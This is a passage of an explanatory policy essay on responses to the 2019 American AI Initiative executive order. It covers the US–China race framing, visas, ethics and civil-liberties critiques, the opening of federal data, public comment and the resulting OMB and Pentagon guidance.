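China's plan partly supports those who saw a contest. It calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and refers to building a first-mover advantage. But it also encourages foreign companies to open research centers in China and proposes joint work on international standards. Gregory Allen of CNAS told the South China Morning Post that competition between the two countries would not necessarily be zero-sum, since the world economy could benefit from AI as it had from electricity.

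Ryan Calo rejected the framing more fundamentally, writing for JURIST that he had no idea what "American AI" meant. He argued that AI is a set of techniques, and that machine learning arguably owed its recent revival to French and Canadian researchers. This is a little uncharitable to the order, which mostly uses the phrase for American research, companies and workers and doesn't describe the techniques themselves as American.

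Calo's argument about consequences is better. The Commerce Department was considering limits on exports of machine learning, and he thought restricting the flow of ideas, as opposed to weapons, made sense only if AI was a high-stakes competition with winners and losers. A government could have narrower security reasons for controlling some software. Still, the more officials think of the whole field as a race, the more easily they can justify broad restrictions.

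Open Philanthropy raised a different concern when it explained its grant to CSET. It thought national security policymakers often focused too much on technological superiority, which does not prevent accidents, and it feared that pursuing superiority single-mindedly could make accidents and arms-race dynamics much worse. The grant page doesn't discuss the order, but the concern applies to any strategy built on keeping a lead.

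Carter accepted that the United States was competing with China but worried about the effect on other countries. He read the order's language on protecting American technology as a clear allusion to Chinese theft of intellectual property. He agreed that theft was an important problem. But he wrote in his CSIS commentary that emphasizing it could become the strategy's "Achilles heel" if it set an adversarial and self-interested tone with partners, or became an excuse to block exchanges of people, investment and technology. He considered alliances one of America's greatest advantages over China, and pointed to Japan's strength in robotics, Germany's use of data in manufacturing, and Canadian and British work on machine learning.

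The order's text mostly supports Carter. It mentions foreign partners and allies three times, but its only instruction to agencies about them is to "explore opportunities" for research collaboration with them, along with companies, universities and others. It sets no deadline for this, though it does set one for the plan to protect American technology. VentureBeat's *Trump's American AI Initiative lacks substance* (2019) went too far in claiming that the initiative failed to address multinational collaboration at all.

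The dispute has continued. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing to China back to the 2017 plan and argues that the race narrative has crowded out meaningful policy and undermined international cooperation. Officials still use similar language. In June 2026, the Brookings podcast *The Beijing Brief* played a clip of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calling the United States an "AI superpower" and placing China second.

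### Citizens first, and no mention of visas

Several critics thought the order neglected researchers from abroad, an obvious source of strength if the aim was to stay ahead of China. Section 7 directs certain fellowship and service programs to favor AI and states that they "shall give preference to American citizens, to the extent permitted by law". The preference covers students, early-career university faculty and military recruits, among others. The section also calls for education and workforce recommendations that focus on American citizens.

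Calo thought this showed a "wide disconnect" between a nativist administration and the realities of higher education. Every serious engineering department he could think of was full of, and enriched by, faculty and students from abroad. Robert Seamans, a professor at New York University's business school, liked the order's market-based approach to regulation but regretted its silence on immigration. In his Forbes article *Trump's American AI Initiative Missed an Opportunity to Address Immigration*, he argued that many leading computer scientists in AI were immigrants and that some had left for Canada, which was issuing work permits to certain skilled workers in as little as two weeks. He wasn't surprised by the omission, given the dispute over the border wall at the time.

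Sigal Samuel made the longest case in a Vox article, which Low (2019) reposted as *Better AI or Less Immigration*. She correctly noted that the words "immigration" and "visa" do not appear in the order. She argued that Trump had to choose between leading in AI and keeping AI jobs for Americans, because his administration had made H-1B visas, which admit skilled foreign workers, slower and harder to get. She also quoted Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who proposed 10,000 new visas for AI specialists.

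Her evidence that talent was already leaving is only suggestive. In one survey, 62 percent of Canadian companies said they had noticed more job applications from the United States. University of Toronto professors reported a 70 percent rise in applications from international students between 2016 and 2017. Neither figure measures how many of the applicants worked on AI or moved.

Other evidence suggests that entry was getting harder. Axios' *Immigration policy could handicap the U.S. in the AI talent race* (2019) reported in September that the government had denied 6 percent of employment-based visa claims in 2015 and was on track to deny nearly a third in 2019. CSET researcher Remco Zwetsloot told Axios that tighter immigration policies were "inconsistent with wanting to lead in AI".

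The citizenship preference probably mattered less than the visa rules. It applies to particular federal programs and doesn't stop a university or company from hiring foreigners. The order couldn't have created Etzioni's 10,000 visas, since Congress sets the main limits on their number. But the administration had found ways to make existing visas harder to get without passing a new law, so it could have told agencies to speed up applications from AI researchers. That would have cost far less than a large research program.

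Critics raised the same objection in Trump's second term. Lawfare reported that Kratsios emphasized electricians and other skilled trades when discussing the AI workforce. He affirmed the value of attracting top foreign scientists only near the end, and proposed no visa reforms to bring them in.

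## The complaints about ethics, civil liberties and public comment

The order refers to civil liberties seven times, usually in the phrase "civil liberties, privacy, and American values" or a close variant. But the words ethics, bias, fairness, accountability and transparency do not appear in the Federal Register text, and the order doesn't define "American values."

That phrase would give an agency little help with cases like those Jeffrey Popyack, a computer scientist at Drexel University, raised on the day of the signing. He supported national investment in AI, but he also pointed out in Courthouse News' *Trump Pushes for US to Commit on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that Amazon had tested a program to evaluate job applicants and found that it consistently rated men higher. He added that police can use AI to predict who will commit a crime and who will be the victim.

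Some early reports credited the order with more than it contains. The Washington Times wrote that it called for "ethics rules", and Courthouse News mentioned safety guidelines. The order's closest provisions call for an OMB memo on regulating AI and a NIST plan for technical standards.

The clause in Section 10 that rules out lawsuits over the order is routine in executive orders, and it doesn't cancel people's rights under other laws. For example, someone whose records an agency mishandled could still rely on the Privacy Act of 1974. But the order gave nobody a new way to challenge a decision made with AI.

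### What the critics wanted instead

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington research group that works on privacy and civil liberties, responded on the day of the signing. EPIC's *White House Executive Order on AI Leaves Key Questions Unanswered* (2019) doesn't identify the questions its title mentions. It mostly promotes an alternative, a set of principles that EPIC had helped to draft and wanted Congress to use as the basis for AI legislation. More than 250 experts and 60 organizations had endorsed the principles.

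The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018) contains twelve of these principles, which ask for much more than the order does:

- **Rights.** People could find out the basis of an AI decision about them, including the factors and logic behind it. They would also have a right to a final decision made by a person.
- **Obligations.** The institution responsible for a system would have to make itself known, prevent unfair bias, and evaluate the system's purpose, benefits and risks before using it. It would have to ensure that decisions were accurate and the data relevant, and protect the system from cyberattacks and the public from physical danger. If humans could no longer control the system, the institution would have to shut it down.
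- **Prohibitions.** No institution could run a secret profiling system, and no national government could give its citizens or residents a general-purpose score.

EPIC had explained the reasoning in October 2018, when it commented on the government's AI research plan. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2018) cites COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants on how likely they are to offend again. The news organization ProPublica had found that COMPAS overestimated the reoffending rate for black defendants and underestimated it for white ones. A defendant who knew what went into the score would have a better chance of contesting it.

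Turning the guidelines into law would still have been difficult. EPIC acknowledged that there was no simple answer to what makes a decision unfair, since it often depends on context. The guideline gives "all individuals" the right to a human decision, but in its comments EPIC interpreted this more narrowly, as a requirement for human assessment where an automated system fails, because people cannot review every stage of an automated process.

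Most of this would have needed an act of Congress, but Trump could have told federal agencies to follow similar rules when they used AI themselves.

Kate Crawford, a co-director of New York University's AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was more positive than EPIC. She told O'Brien of the Associated Press that the order took some steps in the right direction, and she welcomed its plans to accelerate research and regulate AI across industries. But she found the order too light on detail. "AI policy isn't an autonomous vehicle," she said, and without a detailed plan it would "run off the road". She also said the administration had to make sure ethical problems were taken seriously.

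Crawford's complaint about detail is more accurate about the order's treatment of ethics than about the order as a whole. The order required many documents by fixed dates, but none was a set of ethical principles or a review of how AI was affecting people's rights.

Other governments had at least assigned work on AI ethics. VentureBeat noted that Britain and Singapore had asked new bodies to develop ethical standards for AI, and that Germany had formed a 38-person commission on how automated decisions might disrupt society. The German commission had not yet reported, so these countries were ahead mainly in having assigned the work. China's 2017 plan also set a date for its first ethical norms.

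In his JURIST commentary, Ryan Calo said he appreciated the order's "repeated nods to civil liberties and privacy", but he wanted to overhaul how governments buy AI. He argued that they should not buy a system unless they understand how it works and have a way to audit and challenge its decisions. He also wanted vendors to have to waive trade secret protection if someone brings a challenge. Otherwise, a company could refuse to explain the software behind a decision by claiming that its workings are confidential.

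Calo also argued that governments buy so much that their demands could make the whole industry more responsible. That seems plausible for products sold to both public and private buyers. His requirement to understand how a system works might be hard to meet for some kinds of machine learning, which even their developers struggle to explain. But an agency can audit such a system without fully understanding it, for example by checking whether its error rates differ between groups.

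### The worry about opening federal data

Section 5 of the order directs every agency to look for ways to give outside AI researchers more access to its data and models. As an example of the potential benefits, Tom Mitchell, interim dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, told Courthouse News to imagine the medical advances that might follow if all electronic health records had a common format and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention could search them for new insights.

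Health records are also among the data that people most want to keep private. Even after names are removed from a dataset, someone can sometimes identify a person by matching the remaining details, such as a birth date and postal code, with another dataset. Dustin Hillard, chief technology officer of the security company eSentire, told TechTarget that techniques for anonymizing data were starting to show promise, but he saw a significant risk that algorithms would eventually be able to identify people in data that had seemed safe to release. EPIC had similarly warned in its 2018 comments that widely shared datasets carry risks to privacy and security.

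TechTarget's headline claimed that the order "glosses over data privacy". The claim is unfair, because Section 5 contains several safeguards. Agencies have to protect privacy and confidentiality when they increase access to data. When they choose which data to open, they must work with their senior privacy officials to identify the protections that affected people need. They must also identify security concerns about the "association or compilation" of data, which appears to cover the danger of combining datasets. They have to explore access controls for sensitive data.

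These provisions require agencies to "identify" and "explore" but set no standard that data must meet before release. The order mostly relies on existing privacy law for that. Eli Finkelshteyn, who ran the search software company Constructor.IO, thought the government should pass new privacy legislation. Paul Scharre, in his comments for CNAS, also listed data-privacy legislation among the keys to continued innovation.

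Sagar Shah of Fractal Analytics, an AI company, told TechTarget that better access to government data could help AI software overcome biases that come from incomplete or misleading information. Whether it does will depend on how well the government's records represent the population.

### How much say the public had

EPIC had been asking the government to seek public input since the previous year. After the White House held a closed meeting on AI in May 2018, EPIC joined scientific societies and nearly 100 experts in petitioning OSTP to invite public comments on AI policy. The National Science Foundation asked for comments on the government's research plan that September.

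After the order, EPIC's policy director, Caitriona Fitzgerald, told the investigative news site MuckRock that public comment periods "would be welcome" on how agencies should prioritize AI research. She also said that the words accountability, transparency, ethics and fairness were missing from the White House report on the May 2018 meeting. The order lacks them too.

MuckRock's *The Trump administration orders government to speed up its use of AI* noted that OMB had to ask the public how to improve federal data, and called this "the only mention of direct public feedback" in the order. That is wrong, because section 6(b) also required OMB to publish a draft of its memo on regulating AI for public comment before finalizing it. NIST also had to consult companies, academics and nongovernmental groups on its standards plan, but only "as appropriate".

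Other readers noticed the second opening for public comment. *AAII and EAAI* (ACM SIGAI, 2019), a February 21 post by the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, quoted both provisions and said they gave hope for public input. The next day, De, Beam and colleagues (2019), lawyers at Mayer Brown, told companies that the order created "a number of opportunities" to comment.

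Fitzgerald's own complaint still holds after the correction. The two required comment periods covered access to data and the regulation of private AI. Section 4, on research priorities, requires agencies to send their plans to the White House and doesn't mention the public.

NIST went further than the order required by publishing a general request for information in May 2019. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2019), a digital rights group, responded in June. It asked for regular audits to check that AI systems in use remain accurate, fair and within legal and ethical norms. It also recommended "datasheets" recording a dataset's intended uses and known biases, so that buyers and auditors could check vendors' claims.

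OMB (2020) invited comments on its draft memo until March 13, 2020. EPIC submitted its response that day. EPIC (2020) says it asked OMB to extend the guidance to the government's own use of AI, ban secret profiling and general-purpose scoring, and require transparency in automated decisions about people.

### What the OMB memo asked of agencies

The final memo, OMB director Russell Vought's *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020), contains the words that the order lacks. One of its ten principles is fairness and non-discrimination, and another is disclosure and transparency. Vought addressed the memo to all federal agencies, including independent regulators.

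Agencies deciding whether and how to regulate a use of AI should consider whether it produces discriminatory outcomes and whether it might reduce discrimination compared with the existing process. This comparison is sensible, since a lending program with some bias might still treat applicants better than biased loan officers do. But it could also lead an agency to tolerate unfairness that the system's developer could fix.

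The memo suggests that companies may sometimes have to tell people, in language the public can easily understand, when they are dealing with AI. How much companies disclose would depend on the possible harms, the benefits and the state of the technology. Agencies should first consider whether existing law is sufficient. An appendix acknowledges that AI systems are difficult to interpret, which can limit how much transparency an agency can ensure.

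The memo mostly directs agencies to "consider" fairness and transparency, whereas EPIC's guidelines would have required institutions to ensure them. Its language against unnecessary regulation is firmer. Agencies "must avoid" a precautionary approach that holds AI to an impossibly high standard, and should consider new rules only after deciding that federal regulation is necessary. This is closer to the light regulation Daniel Castro had requested than to what EPIC wanted.

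The wording changed somewhat after the comment period. In Vought's January 2020 draft, agencies "should" give the public ample opportunities to take part in making rules, but in the final version they "must". OMB also added a reference to AI uses that violate anti-discrimination laws. It explained that disclosure can help ordinary people understand how a system works and help experts understand how it reached a decision. Other changes favored industry, including a new warning against mandates on companies that would harm innovation. The memo doesn't explain the revisions, so it is hard to know how much the comments influenced them.

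OMB did not adopt EPIC's main requests. The final memo contains neither of the proposed bans, and it still excludes the government's own use of AI.

### The Pentagon's attention to ethics

The Department of Defense released a public summary of its AI strategy on February 12, the day after Trump signed the order. One of the five parts of its approach is "leading in military ethics and AI safety." The department promised to consult outside experts, develop ethical principles for military AI and advocate for global guidelines on military AI. It also promised to fund research into systems that have fewer accidents, resist hacking, minimize bias and explain their results to users.

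Scharre found it "encouraging" that ethics and safety were a major pillar of the strategy, but warned that the department could not carry it out without enough funding. Elsa Kania thought it reflected a recognition that American values must be at the heart of the military's approach.

The Pentagon also had a practical reason to emphasize ethics. Google had decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone video, after some employees protested. MeriTalk's *Ethics a Crucial Link in DoD's AI Strategy* explains that the department needed the talent at such companies and had to ease their employees' concerns.

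Cornillie made the strategy sound more restrictive than its public summary does. He reported pledges to use AI only for defensive purposes and to keep human operators "in the loop". The summary contains neither pledge, and it describes using AI to "generate military advantage". It does cite a 2012 directive requiring that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is looser than requiring a person to approve each action.

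The contrast between the two documents is a little unfair to the White House because they had different purposes. The Pentagon was planning its own use of AI, while the order was mainly about research, training and the regulation of private companies. The Pentagon had also only promised to write principles, though it kept that promise. The Defense Innovation Board, an advisory group, held public discussions and recommended a set of principles in October 2019. The department adopted principles in February 2020, according to its release *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*.

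Civilian agencies waited longer, until December 2020, for instructions about their own use of AI. That month Trump signed Executive Order 13960, which directed agencies to build public trust in AI by protecting Americans' rights and freedoms. The American Civil Liberties Union later credited the order with laying the groundwork for the Biden administration's 2024 rules on government AI, according to Biometric Update's *Rights groups urge US executive branch to keep govt agency AI inventory*.
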